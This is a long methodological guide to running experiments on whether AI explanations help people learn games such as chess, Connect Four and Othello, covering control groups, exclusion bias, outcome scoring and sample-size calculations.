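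Showing one group numerical values instead of explanations tests whether any extra information about a move helps as much as a reason in words. The values show how good the move is and how much worse the alternatives are, but not why. If this group does as well as the group with explanations, people may only have needed to know which decisions mattered. Das and colleagues also included a group that saw values, and its play did not improve.

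People who get explanations spend longer looking at the screen, and the word "because" may make a recommendation more persuasive. Irrelevant text of the same length controls for reading time. An empty reason, such as "because it is the best move", also controls for the appearance of a justification. But either kind of text could distract or annoy people, so those who see real explanations might do better than those who see filler even if the explanations are useless. That could explain the gap between real and empty reasons in Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment. The study also needs a group that sees only recommendations, to show whether the explanations helped or the filler hurt.

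Two kinds of real explanation can also differ in length. Das and Chernova's RGA+ group sometimes saw an extra sentence about a coming checkmate, so a difference between that group and the RGA group could come from the expert facts or the added length.

Showing one group an expert's explanations helps researchers interpret a failure. If people gain from the expert's explanations but not from the machine's, the problem is the machine's text. If neither helps, the game may be too hard, the practice may be too short, or people may need only the recommendation.

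Studies differ in what they mean by "expert" explanations. Das and colleagues' expert group saw the same template sentences as the machine group, but always with the correct one chosen, so the comparison measures the effect of retrieval errors. Cui and colleagues took their expert text from a chess book, and the text differed from the machine's in length, style and the replies it covered. A teacher could use that comparison to choose between the two texts, but it doesn't show what makes one better.

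Few studies can afford all six groups. If a study can pay for only three, the best choices are usually no help, recommendations only, and recommendations with the machine's explanations. In a game where people tend to ignore recommendations, I would next add a group that sees an irrelevant or empty text. If the help comes from a chat coach, the comparison group could talk to a coach that names the best move on request but never gives a reason.

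### Assigning people to groups

These comparisons only work if the researcher decides what each player sees, preferably at random. *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) studies a game, ExAG, in which players decide for themselves. The game is cooperative, not adversarial. An AI system secretly picks one image from a set, and a person tries to identify it by asking questions. The AI's answers are sometimes wrong, so explanations can help the person judge which ones to trust. An explanation might highlight the part of the image that influenced an answer, or show how the AI answers related questions.

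In the first version, about 60 people in six teams played 206 games and could buy explanations with points. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations at least once and 28% of the 49 games in which they never did. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could have causes other than the explanations. Keener or more careful players may have bought more explanations, and players who asked more questions had more opportunities to buy them.

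Practice could also explain part of the gap, because players used explanations in 61% of the first 103 games and 91% of the last 103. Suppose explanations were useless, and practice alone raised the win rate from 33% in the first half to 53% in the second. Players would then win about 45% of games with explanations and 37% of games without them, an apparent benefit of 8 points, because most games without explanations came early. Practice would have to raise the win rate by about 46 points to explain the whole gap, so it is unlikely to be the only cause. If people buy explanations mainly when they are losing, the comparison could instead make explanations look less helpful than they are.

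Ray and colleagues then ran a controlled version with 69 people and 1,469 games. They randomly assigned each person a type of explanation or none. Those with explanations alternated between five games without them and five with them.

| Type of explanation | Win rate with explanations | Same people without |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts of the image | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Answers to related questions | 71.5% | 64.5% |
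| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| All types together | 69.3% | 64.3% |

The overall advantage shrank from 19 points to 5. The two versions also differed in the number of images and the way they displayed explanations, so self-selection may not account for all of the change. Ray and colleagues report a larger improvement of 8.1 points, but they compare games with explanations to everyone's first five games, when players had the least practice. Even the 5-point figure may partly reflect practice, because each player started without explanations. A group that never saw explanations did not clearly improve over time, which suggests that the effect of practice was small. Having half the players start with explanations would have controlled for it.

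In the same experiment, players won less often with explanations that other people rated as wrong than with no explanations. Ray and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation can make a player reject a correct answer. But they didn't assign wrong explanations at random, and these explanations tended to accompany wrong answers, which would lower the win rate by themselves. To measure the harm from wrong explanations alone, a researcher could keep the AI's answers the same and randomly replace some correct explanations with wrong ones.

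Some systems are designed to show explanations only when people ask. A study can keep that feature by randomly assigning who gets a button that shows them. The researcher then compares everyone who had the button, including those who never pressed it, with everyone who didn't have it.

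## Arranging repeated games and controlling for skill

Random assignment makes groups equal only on average, and in a small study one group can easily get the better players. The order of the games also determines which kinds of improvement researchers can detect.

### The standard sequence

A full study has five stages: practice games, a pre-test, games with explanations, a post-test without them, and a delayed test days or weeks later.

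Participants learn the rules and controls in practice games that don't count. Without these games, pre-test scores are too low, and every group then seems to improve.

The pre-test measures starting skill. A randomised comparison is fair without it, but researchers need it to check whether one group got stronger players by luck, and whether explanations helped beginners more than experienced players. Measuring skill at the end is no substitute, because the explanations may have changed it. But a pre-test can have side effects. Blackwell et al. discuss survey experiments in which questions asked beforehand change how people respond to what follows, sometimes for weeks. A hard pre-test might likewise make players pay more attention to advice. A designer can check for this by skipping the pre-test for a random part of the sample and seeing whether the explanations work equally well there.

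The games with explanations measure assisted performance, and some studies end with those games. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles: one for practice, two as a baseline and five with whatever assistance their group received. They then filled in a questionnaire. This order can show whether the assistance helped with those five puzzles, but not whether anyone learned from it.

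The post-test measures unassisted performance. Losing a help panel can itself be disruptive, so the control group should lose a panel too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The control group's sidebar contained worked solutions to the pre-test problems. Both sidebars disappeared before the final three problems. In a game study, the control group's panel could show the rules.

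A delayed test separates lasting knowledge from the memory of positions seen ten minutes ago. *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, for example, gave students a surprise test after 45 days. The surprise keeps people from revising, but more of them will fail to return after a longer wait.

### One session or several days

A single session is cheap, few people drop out, and there is no time for outside practice, but there is also little time to learn. Das and Chernova spread 27 endgames over three days. Each day, people played three games without help, three with the help assigned to their group, and three more without help. Only the first three games on day one came before any help. The first three games on each of the next two days also served as delayed tests, because about a day had passed since the last explanation.

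The researchers found no significant change within a day but clear learning from one day to the next. If they had stopped after one session, they would probably have reported that the explanations had no effect.

Much longer schedules are possible with people who already like the game. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes a 12-week online training experiment with 216 chess club members, who practised at home. Over 12 weeks, people also attend lessons and play elsewhere. Random assignment balances these activities across groups at the start, but enjoyable explanations may lead people to play more, and they may improve because of the extra play. Researchers should therefore record how many games each person played inside and outside the study.

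Dropouts can also bias the comparison. If people without help get bored and leave, only the keenest of them remain for the final test. Das and Chernova raised the payment from $2 on the first day to $4 and then $6, which gave everyone a reason to come back.

### The same boards or a random order

Das and Chernova gave everyone the same boards in the same order. This makes groups easy to compare, because nobody wins more often just by getting easier positions.

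The drawback is that improvement over time can't be separated from differences in difficulty. Suppose people without help win 40% of their games on day one and 60% on day three. They may have improved, or the boards on day three may have been easier. Comparing the groups on day three is still fair, but nobody can tell how much either group learned.

Shuffling the boards for each person solves this, since every board then appears equally often at each stage. But it adds noise, because one person's pre-test may be much harder than another's. A good compromise is to make two sets of boards that were about equally difficult in the pilot. Half of each group gets set A as the pre-test and set B as the post-test, and the other half gets the reverse.

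### One condition for each person, or both

Researchers can have each person play some games with explanations and some without, instead of splitting people into groups. Differences in skill then largely cancel out, because each person is compared with themselves. Researchers usually counterbalance the order, so that half the people start with explanations and half start without.

Counterbalancing works well against the effects of practice and tiredness. If everyone's win rate rises by five percentage points in the second half, regardless of which half has the explanations, both conditions benefit equally.

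Having the same people play under each condition doesn't work when one condition changes how they play in the next. Suppose people win 40% of games without help and 60% with explanations on screen, but remember enough of what they read to win 55% after the explanations disappear.

| Order | First ten games | Last ten games |
|---|---|---|
| No help, then explanations | 40% | 60% |
| Explanations, then no help | 60% | 55% |

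The average win rate is 60% with explanations and 47.5% without. The study would report a benefit of 12.5 points when the explanations added 20, and the reported benefit would shrink further if people learned more.

In drug trials, researchers can often wait until the first drug has left the body, but players can't be made to forget a good idea, and a note about an opponent's flaw is especially hard to unlearn. The first ten games in the table still give the right answer, 60% against 40%, but using only those games makes the study a comparison between groups again.

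The same problem may affect Ray and colleagues' image-guessing game, in which players alternated between games with and without explanations. Anything the players learned about the AI's mistakes would also have helped them in the games without explanations, so the 5-point gap may be smaller than the explanations' true effect.

A study of learning should assign each person to only one condition. Assigning each person to both conditions makes sense when the help has little effect on later games, as with a single suggested move in an unusual position.

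### Screening questions and ratings

The easiest way to control for skill is to ask participants about it. Li and colleagues turned away anyone who agreed with the statement "I am a skilled Connect Four player", or the same statement about Othello. They also removed people who found the best first move and were more than moderately confident in it. Participants made that move before the AI coach appeared, so the coach could not have affected who stayed.

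Such questions can identify obvious experts, but they are little help in measuring everyone else's skill. Even among people who never had the coach, the answers barely predicted later Othello scores. The researchers call the measures coarse, and their screening had already removed the strongest players, which left less variation to predict.

A rating from a game site is much better evidence of skill, since it can reflect hundreds of games. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) recruited 21 people from a chess club and matched each with a computer opponent close to their rating in blitz, a fast form of chess. But someone who is good at fast games may be less good at slow endgames, and ratings from different sites aren't on the same scale. Beginners have no rating, so studies that teach people a new game need a pre-test.

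### How noisy a short pre-test is

Three games are weak evidence of a player's skill. Someone who wins half their games in the long run has a one in eight chance of winning all three and the same chance of losing all three, so a quarter of such players will look either very strong or very weak.

The intraclass correlation measures the problem. If it is 0.2, differences between players account for a fifth of the variation in single-game results, and the rest comes from luck, the position and passing lapses. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this into the reliability of a longer test, meaning the share of variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them:

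reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of games and r is the intraclass correlation. For three games, the reliability is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. For ten games, it is 2/2.8, or about 0.71.

| Games in the pre-test | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

In a typical three-game pre-test, more than half the variation is noise. Few studies have time for sixteen games before the main experiment, but short endgames allow more episodes in the same time, and scoring each move can give more information per episode.

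### Using the pre-test

A pre-test is most useful before anyone is assigned to a group. In stratified assignment, the researcher sorts people into bands by skill and then randomises within each band. If 30 of 60 people are strong players, simple randomisation into four groups of 15 could easily put ten of them in one group and five in another. Stratifying puts seven or eight in each. A noisy pre-test makes the bands less accurate, but it can't bias the comparison, because chance still decides which group each person in a band joins.

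The pre-test can also help in the analysis, but subtracting it from the post-test score is often a mistake. Subtraction adds the pre-test's noise to the post-test's, and it makes the comparison more precise only if the two scores correlate above 0.5. With three games in each test and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the correlation would be about 0.43. The changes would then have about 14% more variance than the post-test scores alone, so ignoring the pre-test would be better than subtracting it. A regression that includes the pre-test score avoids the problem by giving a noisy pre-test less weight.

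### Removing people after assignment

Researchers often want to drop people who don't seem to belong in the study. This is safe if the reason dates from before anyone received help, but risky if it arose later, because the help may have affected who gets dropped. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that social scientists often distort their results this way without noticing.

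Das and Chernova recruited 68 people and excluded eight who missed a day or won every game. They reasoned that anyone who won every game was probably an expert from the start, which may be true, but good explanations can also help a strong player win every game.

An invented example shows the problem. One group of 20 people sees explanations and another group of 20 does not. In each group, 15 people would win 40% of their games with or without explanations, and the other five are strong players. Without explanations, one strong player wins every game and four win 80% of their games. With explanations, four win every game and one wins 80%.

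| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| After removing those who won every game | 48.4% | 42.5% |

Before eight people were removed, the explanations raised the win rate by 3 points, but afterward they seem to have lowered it by almost 6. Das and Chernova don't report how many of the eight came from each group, so readers can't tell whether the removals made the explanations look better or worse. With only 60 people left, removing a few more from one group than the other could affect the result.

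Some exclusion rules can remove people from only one group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, asked people in the AI groups whether they had used the AI, and used mismatches between their answers and the usage logs to filter people out. The group without AI wasn't asked this question, so its careless members could stay. An attention check that everyone takes before assignment would treat the groups equally.

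Requiring extra work from one group can skew a comparison in the same way as removing participants. In the Othello study by Li and colleagues, people with the coach had to send at least five messages, while the comparison group had no one to message. If impatient people quit rather than write, those left in the coached group would be more patient, and perhaps better at Othello for that reason.

Removing players for errors on the final test is even worse, because those errors are part of the outcome. If explanations prevent some errors, more weak players will remain in the explanation group and lower its average.

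The safest main analysis includes every player in the group they were assigned to. A second analysis can leave out doubtful cases, as long as the paper gives how many were removed from each group and why. If some players never finished, researchers can at least check whether the conclusion would still hold if all the missing players in one group had done badly and all those in the other had done well.

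### Why weak players improve without help

Studies of teaching often admit only weak players, since they have the most to learn. If researchers select these players with a short pre-test, their results will usually improve even without teaching, because some of them just had a bad day and will play closer to their usual level in the next games. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The reliability of the pre-test shows how large the effect is:

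expected later win rate = group average + reliability × (pre-test win rate − group average)

Suppose the average player wins 50% of games and the pre-test has three games and a reliability of 0.43. Someone who lost all three should win about 29% of later games (50 − 0.43 × 50). After a ten-game pre-test, someone who lost all ten should win about 14%.

Suppose a study keeps everyone who won at most one of three pre-test games. Under the same assumptions and a typical spread of skill, that is about half of applicants. Their average win rate is 20% in the pre-test and 37% afterwards. A researcher with no control group could easily report that explanations raised the win rate by 17 points.

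A control group chosen by the same rule will show the same improvement, so comparing the two groups cancels it out. But researchers can still make the mistake when they look at subgroups. Players with the lowest pre-test scores will nearly always show the largest gains, so a claim that explanations help beginners most needs a comparison with equally low scorers who got no explanations. Researchers can also get an unbiased baseline by choosing players with one set of games and measuring their starting scores with another.

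### Why people who ask for feedback are not a fair comparison group

Websites have records of millions of games, so researchers can compare people who use an AI's feedback with people who don't without running an experiment. *Who Benefits from AI?*, by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, uses such records to study who asks for feedback and whether those people get better.

Their data come from Lichess, a free chess site where anyone can have Stockfish analyse a finished game. The analysis rates each move and shows the best one, but it doesn't give reasons in words. Lichess shows whether a game was analysed but not who requested it. The researchers therefore used only games against computer opponents, where the request almost certainly came from the human player. They took up to 50 rated games from each person, which gave them 403,010 games by 52,251 people over more than five years.

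Players requested feedback on 15% of games, and 71% of players never requested it. The chance of a request was 21% after a win or draw and 11% after a loss. A player rated about 300 points higher had about 23% higher odds of analysing a loss.

The researchers measured improvement by move accuracy, a score out of 100 based on Stockfish's evaluation of each move. The average was 88. They compared each person's games with that person's other games so that lasting differences in talent between players would not affect the result.

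The total number of games a player had analysed made no difference to later accuracy. But each analysed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 points, and each analysed win with a fall of 0.05. At that rate, a player would need to analyse 20 losses to gain one point, and the average player analysed only 1.2 games of any kind. In a separate estimate, the gain per analysed game was 0.037 for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half.

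Someone who starts to take chess seriously may analyse more losses and also solve puzzles, read books and think longer about each move. Comparing people with their own past doesn't control for this change in motivation, so it can't by itself establish that people learn from their mistakes or get complacent when they study their wins.

Riedl and Bogert tried to correct for this. They used two factors that affect whether people request feedback but shouldn't otherwise affect how well they play. These were whether the player had used the feature before and how many games other people had analysed that day. After the correction, feedback had an effect of about zero, whether the feedback was on wins, losses or both. They conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without feedback.

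The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A player may discover the feature because they have become more serious about chess, and in that case the correction does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of motivation.

Regression to the mean could also explain much of the difference between analysing wins and analysing losses. Accuracy in lost games was about five points lower than in other games, so a typical loss was about two points below average. If a player analyses one loss, in game 25 of 50, and learns nothing from it, that game still lowers the average of the first 25 games by about 0.1 points. It doesn't affect the last 25, so the player seems to improve by 0.1 points after the analysis. Analysing a win produces a similar apparent fall. These false effects are at least as large as the ones the researchers found.

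If this is the reason, the effects should shrink as each player contributes more games, because one unusual game then matters less. In a separate check, the gain per analysed loss did shrink, from 0.11 points with up to 30 games per player to 0.06 with up to 50 and 0.03 with up to 70. But it would also shrink if people learned most from their first few analyses.

A further check found the opposite pattern. The researchers looked at how about 2,500 of these players did against other people after analysing games against computers. These results didn't include the analysed games, so those games couldn't distort the averages in the same way. Each analysed loss was associated with a gain of 0.15 points, while analysed wins had no clear effect. The gain was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left analysed wins out of the calculation. Feedback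 on losses may therefore help a little, but these records aren't enough to establish that it does.

The study gives much better evidence about who chooses to get feedback. People who choose it, and especially those who choose to study their defeats, differ from other players in skill and probably in motivation. A researcher who compared users with non-users would wrongly attribute those differences to the AI.

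Randomising access to an AI does not control for how people choose to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of research on learning with AI, covers several experiments with this limitation. Differences in results between people who asked for reasons and people who asked for answers may still come from differences between the people themselves.

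## Measuring performance by wins and by finer scores

To calculate a win rate, researchers need a rule for games that nobody wins. Das and Chernova stopped each endgame after ten moves and used this formula:

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws + ½ × stopped games) / all games

A player with four wins, one draw, two losses and two stopped games scores 5.5 points from nine games, or 61%, if each stopped game counts as half a point. If stopped games count as losses, the player scores 4.5 points, or 50%. If the researcher drops them, the player scores 4.5 points from seven games, or 64%.

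The rule can even determine which group scores higher. For example, explanations might encourage people to attack, so that they win more, lose more and rarely run out of moves.

| | Won | Stopped | Lost | Win rate if a stopped game is half a win | Win rate if a stopped game is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Explanations | 50% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 50% |

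The best rule for scoring unfinished games depends on the starting positions. A perfect player could win any of Das and Chernova's endgames in fewer than five moves, so someone who hasn't won after ten has failed at the task, and researchers have good reason to count that game as a loss. An unfinished full game between equal players is more like a draw.

Dropping games that the timer stopped is riskier, because slow players may differ from the rest. Li and colleagues excluded ten of 111 people from one analysis of the assisted Othello round because their games had timed out. Some may have run out of time because they were talking to the coach.

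Counting a draw as half a win also changes the result from a probability of winning to an expected score, as LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out. A 50% score could come from ten draws or from five wins and five losses. The chess program Leela Chess Zero has predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019. A paper can similarly report all the counts for each group, including stopped games, so that readers can apply their own scoring rule.

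### Why a win is a coarse measure

Even a short endgame involves several decisions, and the result reduces them to a single number. Someone who plays five good moves and then blunders gets the same zero as someone who blunders on the first move. A three-game test has only seven possible scores, even with half points for draws.

Wins are even less informative when most people lose, as in Li and colleagues' Othello study. In the first puzzle, people with the coach finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without it, but both averages are losing scores.

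Finer scores capture such improvements. But each depends on someone's idea of good play and can rise without people winning more often.

### Scoring the moves

Das and Chernova also calculated a percentile rank for each move. Stockfish rates all N legal moves, and k is the chosen move's place in the list, counting from the worst:

percentile rank = 100 × (k − 1) / (N − 1)

The best move scores 100 and the worst scores 0, but the ranking ignores how much better one move is than the next. If only one of 31 legal moves wins, the second-best move gives up the win but still scores 97. In a position where the best ten of 31 moves all win, the tenth-best scores only 70. The formula also divides by zero when there is just one legal move, so researchers have to leave out forced moves.

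A simpler score is the number of optimal moves. Li and colleagues used it for Connect Four, where people could score from 0 to 3 on the puzzle without help. They found this range too narrow, which was one reason they ran a second study with Othello.

Luck also matters with so few moves. If seven columns are open each time and only one is best, someone guessing at random has a 37% chance of finding at least one optimal move in three. The count treats a slight inaccuracy and a blunder as equally wrong. And if "optimal" means keeping the best result still possible, every move in a lost position is optimal.

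### Scoring the final position

In Othello, a player's final disc count ranges from 0 to 64 and can be calculated without an engine. But players win by having more discs than their opponent, not by having as many as possible. A rise from 20 to 26 discs counts as much as a rise from 30 to 36, although only the second turns a loss into a win. A player who is safely ahead may also give up a few discs to avoid risk, which lowers their score.

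Splitting such a score into "success" and "failure" loses detail and can mislead. In one part of their analysis, Li and colleagues set the threshold for success at 32 discs in the assisted round but at 28.5, the median, in the unassisted rounds. Someone who averaged 30 discs without the coach therefore counted as successful, even though 30 discs is a losing score. Their main analysis avoided this problem by using the full disc count.

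For chess, researchers can ask an engine how good the final position is. Engines usually answer in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Cui and colleagues turned centipawns (cp) into a win probability with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × cp))

| Advantage in centipawns | Win probability |
|---|---|
| −300 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 300 | 75% |
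| 1,000 | 98% |

The conversion is useful because the same loss in centipawns can be serious or trivial. In Lichess's example, a 300-centipawn mistake cuts the win probability from 50% to 25% in an equal position, but only from 99.6% to 98.8% for a player who is already 1,500 centipawns ahead.

Lichess bases its win percentage on games between players rated about 2300, who are far better than novices at winning from a good position, so the percentage is not a participant's chance of winning. In Stockfish's documentation, an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of a win when two copies of the engine play each other. If nearly all the other games end in draws, the expected score is about 75%, compared with 59% on Lichess's scale.

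Researchers who want a true forecast can fit their own curve. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* describes the method for top players. It starts with about 4,500 games, keeps those in which the players' ratings differed by less than 50 points, and calculates how well players scored after reaching a given advantage. Researchers could do the same with novices' games from a pilot, if there are enough of them. Otherwise, the win probability is best treated as a grade for the position.

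The scale can also shift when the engine changes. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) includes a proposed Stockfish update that would change an old score of 78 centipawns to about 100. By the Lichess formula, the grade for the same position would rise from 57% to 59%. Researchers should therefore score every game with the same engine version and search settings, and report both in the paper.

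Lichess also publishes an accuracy score, based on how much win probability each move loses. It is convenient but a poor main outcome. In lopsided positions, most moves barely change the winning chances, so a player who blunders early and plays on in a hopeless position can still get a high score. Lichess has also adjusted the whole-game score to match players' expectations. The average win probability lost per move is easier to interpret, especially if everyone faces the same positions.

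### Testing more than one line of play

All these scores depend on what the opponent happened to do. A player may know how to answer the most likely reply but not the others. Cui and colleagues check for this with tree-expanded puzzle playing, which tests the player against several replies.

1. The player makes the first move of the puzzle.
2. An engine picks several good replies for the opponent, usually three.
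3. The player answers each reply, and the engine evaluates the three resulting positions.
4. The test continues from the position that is worst for the player. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends, and the engine's evaluation of the last position is the score.

Suppose a player's answers to the three replies leave win probabilities of 85%, 80% and 30%. An ordinary puzzle would include only the engine's top-ranked reply, and the player would score 85%. The expanded test also includes the other two replies, and the 30% shows that the player doesn't know how to meet the third.

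Following only the worst branch keeps the test short. A player with two more turns answers 3 + 3 = 6 positions, instead of the 3 + 9 = 12 needed to follow every branch. But the engine may leave out the reply that would have caused the player the most trouble. It chooses replies that are strong against good play, and a novice may be more likely to fall for a trap that a good player would avoid. The player's true worst case could therefore be lower than the score.

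Cui and colleagues had to change the method for people because they scored the answers afterwards and couldn't ask for more moves. They asked each participant for a move in every position that could arise if the participant kept playing the best move. To score the answers, they followed the worst branch until the participant's move differed from the engine's choice, and evaluated the position there. Further play could have exposed more weaknesses, so this score is also an upper limit.

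In this version, people who get the first move wrong can see the right one in the later positions, where it has already been played. Participants therefore shouldn't be able to change earlier answers, and a study of learning should count these positions as practice.

A study's conclusion can depend on how many replies the opponent has. With a machine-written description, the language model o3 played perfectly when the opponent had one reply (a score of 0.72), but its score fell to 0.62 when the opponent had three. People scored slightly higher with the machine's descriptions than with a chess book's when there was one reply (0.60 vs. 0.57), and slightly lower when there were three (0.51 vs. 0.53). These human differences are small compared with the spread between participants, so the reversal is only a hint. But it fits the pattern for o3, and a test with a single reply would not have shown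 it.

The method measures how well a player copes with the worst of several replies, not how often the player would win. It suits a study of whether an explanation conveys a complete plan, and it could supplement ordinary games in a win-rate study.

### Reading a series of games

When people play many games, researchers can plot each group's results over time. The starting level, slope (how fast results improve) and final level of this learning curve all matter, but an average over all the games combines them into one number.

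In this invented example, two groups play five blocks of games. Reading the explanations distracts people at first but helps them later.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% | 46% | 38% |
| Explanations | 30% | 24% | 32% | 46% | 58% | 38% |

The averages are identical, but the group with explanations finishes 12 points ahead. A straight line fitted to each row rises by 4 points per block without explanations and 7.8 points with them.

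The starting level should come from the pre-test. The final level is the best evidence of what people can do by the end. The slope uses every block, so one unlucky result affects it less, but it can mislead when the curve isn't straight. In the example, a straight line hides the early dip. A group that improves quickly and then reaches a ceiling can also have a shallower slope than one that improves slowly throughout.

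Games with help and games without it need separate curves. If a study alternates between them, a single curve will zigzag, and its slope will depend on where the series starts and stops.

Das and Chernova plotted win rates for each day but averaged percentile ranks over all three days. The groups' win rates did not differ significantly on the first day and diverged later, so a three-day average dilutes any later difference. This may be one reason the two measures gave different results on whether the fullest explanations helped more than recommendations alone.

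Points on a curve are also noisy, so a dip or jump in one block usually means little. If 15 people play three games each and win about half, the group's win rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if every game is independent.

### When the score rewards what the explanation teaches

In the Connect Four experiment by Das and colleagues, players earned points for moves that matched the concepts named in the explanations: 10 for a winning move, 5 for blocking a win, 1 for making three in a row and 1 for taking the centre. Other moves earned nothing. A player's score was their total points divided by their number of moves.

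The researchers chose these values because they helped an AI agent learn the game, not because they measured how well people play. Under this system, a loser can outscore a winner. Suppose one player makes three in a row once and then wins on the tenth move, scoring 11 points, or 1.1 per move. Another player blocks two wins, makes three in a row three times, takes the centre twice and loses after ten moves, scoring 15 points, or 1.5 per move.

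People who saw the system's explanations gained an average of about 0.22 points per move, or about three points in a game where the player makes 15 moves. Placing three more discs in the centre would be enough to produce that gain. Someone who had read "it provides center dominance" several times might well play in the centre more often without winning more games.

The improvement may still have been real, since blocks and wins earned most of the points and both matter in Connect Four. But Das and colleagues don't report how often participants won, so readers can't check. They may have had a good reason to use a finer score, because the opponent was a well-trained agent and novices may have beaten it too rarely for wins to be informative.

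A score like this is good evidence that people noticed and used the concepts. To show that they also played better, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the explanations, such as the result of the game. A designer can check a score for this dependence by imagining a player who follows the explanations exactly but is no more likely to win. If that player's score would rise, the score shouldn't be the main outcome.

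A milder overlap arises when the same engine gives the advice and grades the moves. In games with help, anyone who copies Stockfish's recommendation gets a perfect percentile rank from Stockfish. Even after the help is gone, people may have learned to favor the moves Stockfish ranks higher among those that win equally well. Grading with a different engine reduces this problem. If the game is small enough to solve completely, researchers can avoid it by giving full marks to every move that keeps the win.

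### Choosing one main outcome in advance

A study that records wins, percentile ranks, optimal moves and engine evaluations has several chances to find a difference by luck. With five independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, it would find at least one significant result about 23% of the time even if the explanations had no effect. The figure is lower when the outcomes are related, as they are here, but still above 5%.

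Researchers should therefore choose one primary outcome in advance and base the main conclusion on it. They need to write down the rules for wins and draws, the exact formula for any finer score, the games that formula covers and how it treats forced moves.

Win rate is the best primary outcome when people win about half their games and play enough of them. When wins are rare or there is time for only a few games, a finer score is more sensitive. The paper should then also report the win rate for the same games, so readers can see whether better moves led to more wins.

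A study of what players learn about a particular opponent should nearly always use win rate. An engine scores a move by how well it works against strong replies, so it may give a low score to a trap that beats that opponent every time. If players' win rate rises while their engine scores fall, they may have learned what the explanation was meant to teach.

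## Sample size and analysis when each person plays many games

Das and Chernova had 15 people in each group, and each person played 18 games without help, for a total of 270 games per group. Those games provide less information than 270 games by different people would, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. By the tenth game the researchers already have a fair idea of how good that person is, so the next eight games add little about that person and nothing about how other people would do.

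The example calculations below assume two groups of equal size that each win about 50% of their games, and an intraclass correlation, written ρ, of 0.2. Players' long-run win rates then have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of players would win between 28% and 72% of their games. The calculations use a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference in either direction when the explanations do nothing. They also assume 80% power, which is the chance of a significant result if the true difference is as large as assumed.

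### The design effect

The design effect is the number of times more games a study needs because the same people play repeatedly. If each person plays m games,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, because a person's games are then no more alike than games by different people. It rises to m when ρ is 1, because each person then either wins every game or loses every game, and 18 games from one person give only as much information as one game.

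In the example, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.2 = 4.4, so the 270 games in each group provide about as much information as 61 independent games (270 / 4.4).

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) explains that the formula comes from medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. In a game study, each player corresponds to a clinic and each game to a patient.

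The smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is

detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 / effective games per group)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single result when wins and losses are equally likely. With 61 effective games, the smallest difference the study can detect with 80% power is about 25 percentage points. A researcher who put 270 into the formula instead would get 12 points and think the study was about twice as sensitive as it is.

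A study this small can still find a significant result, but the size of that result will be misleading. Suppose the true benefit is 10 points. The study has about a 20% chance of detecting it, and the observed difference has to reach about 18 points to be significant. So every significant result in the right direction would overstate the benefit by at least 8 points. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against assuming that an effect so large in so small a sample must be real.

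### How many people to recruit

Turning the formula round gives the number of effective games needed. For a difference of 10 points, it is 2 × 0.25 × 2.8² / 0.1², or 392 per group. Then

people per group = 392 × design effect / m

If each person plays 18 games, the design effect is 4.4 and the study needs 392 × 4.4 / 18, or 96 people. At six games each, the design effect falls to 2 and the study needs 131 people. If each person plays only once, it needs 392.

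Adding games per person can make up for having fewer people only up to a point. As m grows, the design effect divided by m approaches ρ, so the number of people needed per group approaches 392 × 0.2, or about 79. With fewer people than that, a study can't reach 80% power for a 10-point difference, however many games each person plays. Hemming and colleagues faced the same limit when planning a breastfeeding trial with 20 teams of midwives in each group. If ρ were 0.07, the top of their range, no number of mothers per team would have given them 80% power to detect a rise from 40% to 50%.

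The best number of games per person depends on how much each person costs relative to each game. If recruiting and instructing one person costs as much as ten games, having each person play six games is about the cheapest way to detect a 10-point difference in win rate.

The required sample size depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is unknown before the study. At 18 games each, the study needs 59 people per group if ρ is 0.1 and 133 if it is 0.3. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20, but those describe people who share a class or a clinic, and one person's games may well be more alike. A pilot gives a rough estimate of ρ, and planning for a somewhat higher value is safer. Letting people choose how many games to play also reduces precision. With ρ at 0.2, if the average is still 18 games but the standard deviation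 is 9, the required number rises from 96 to 116 people per group.

### What a pre-test saves

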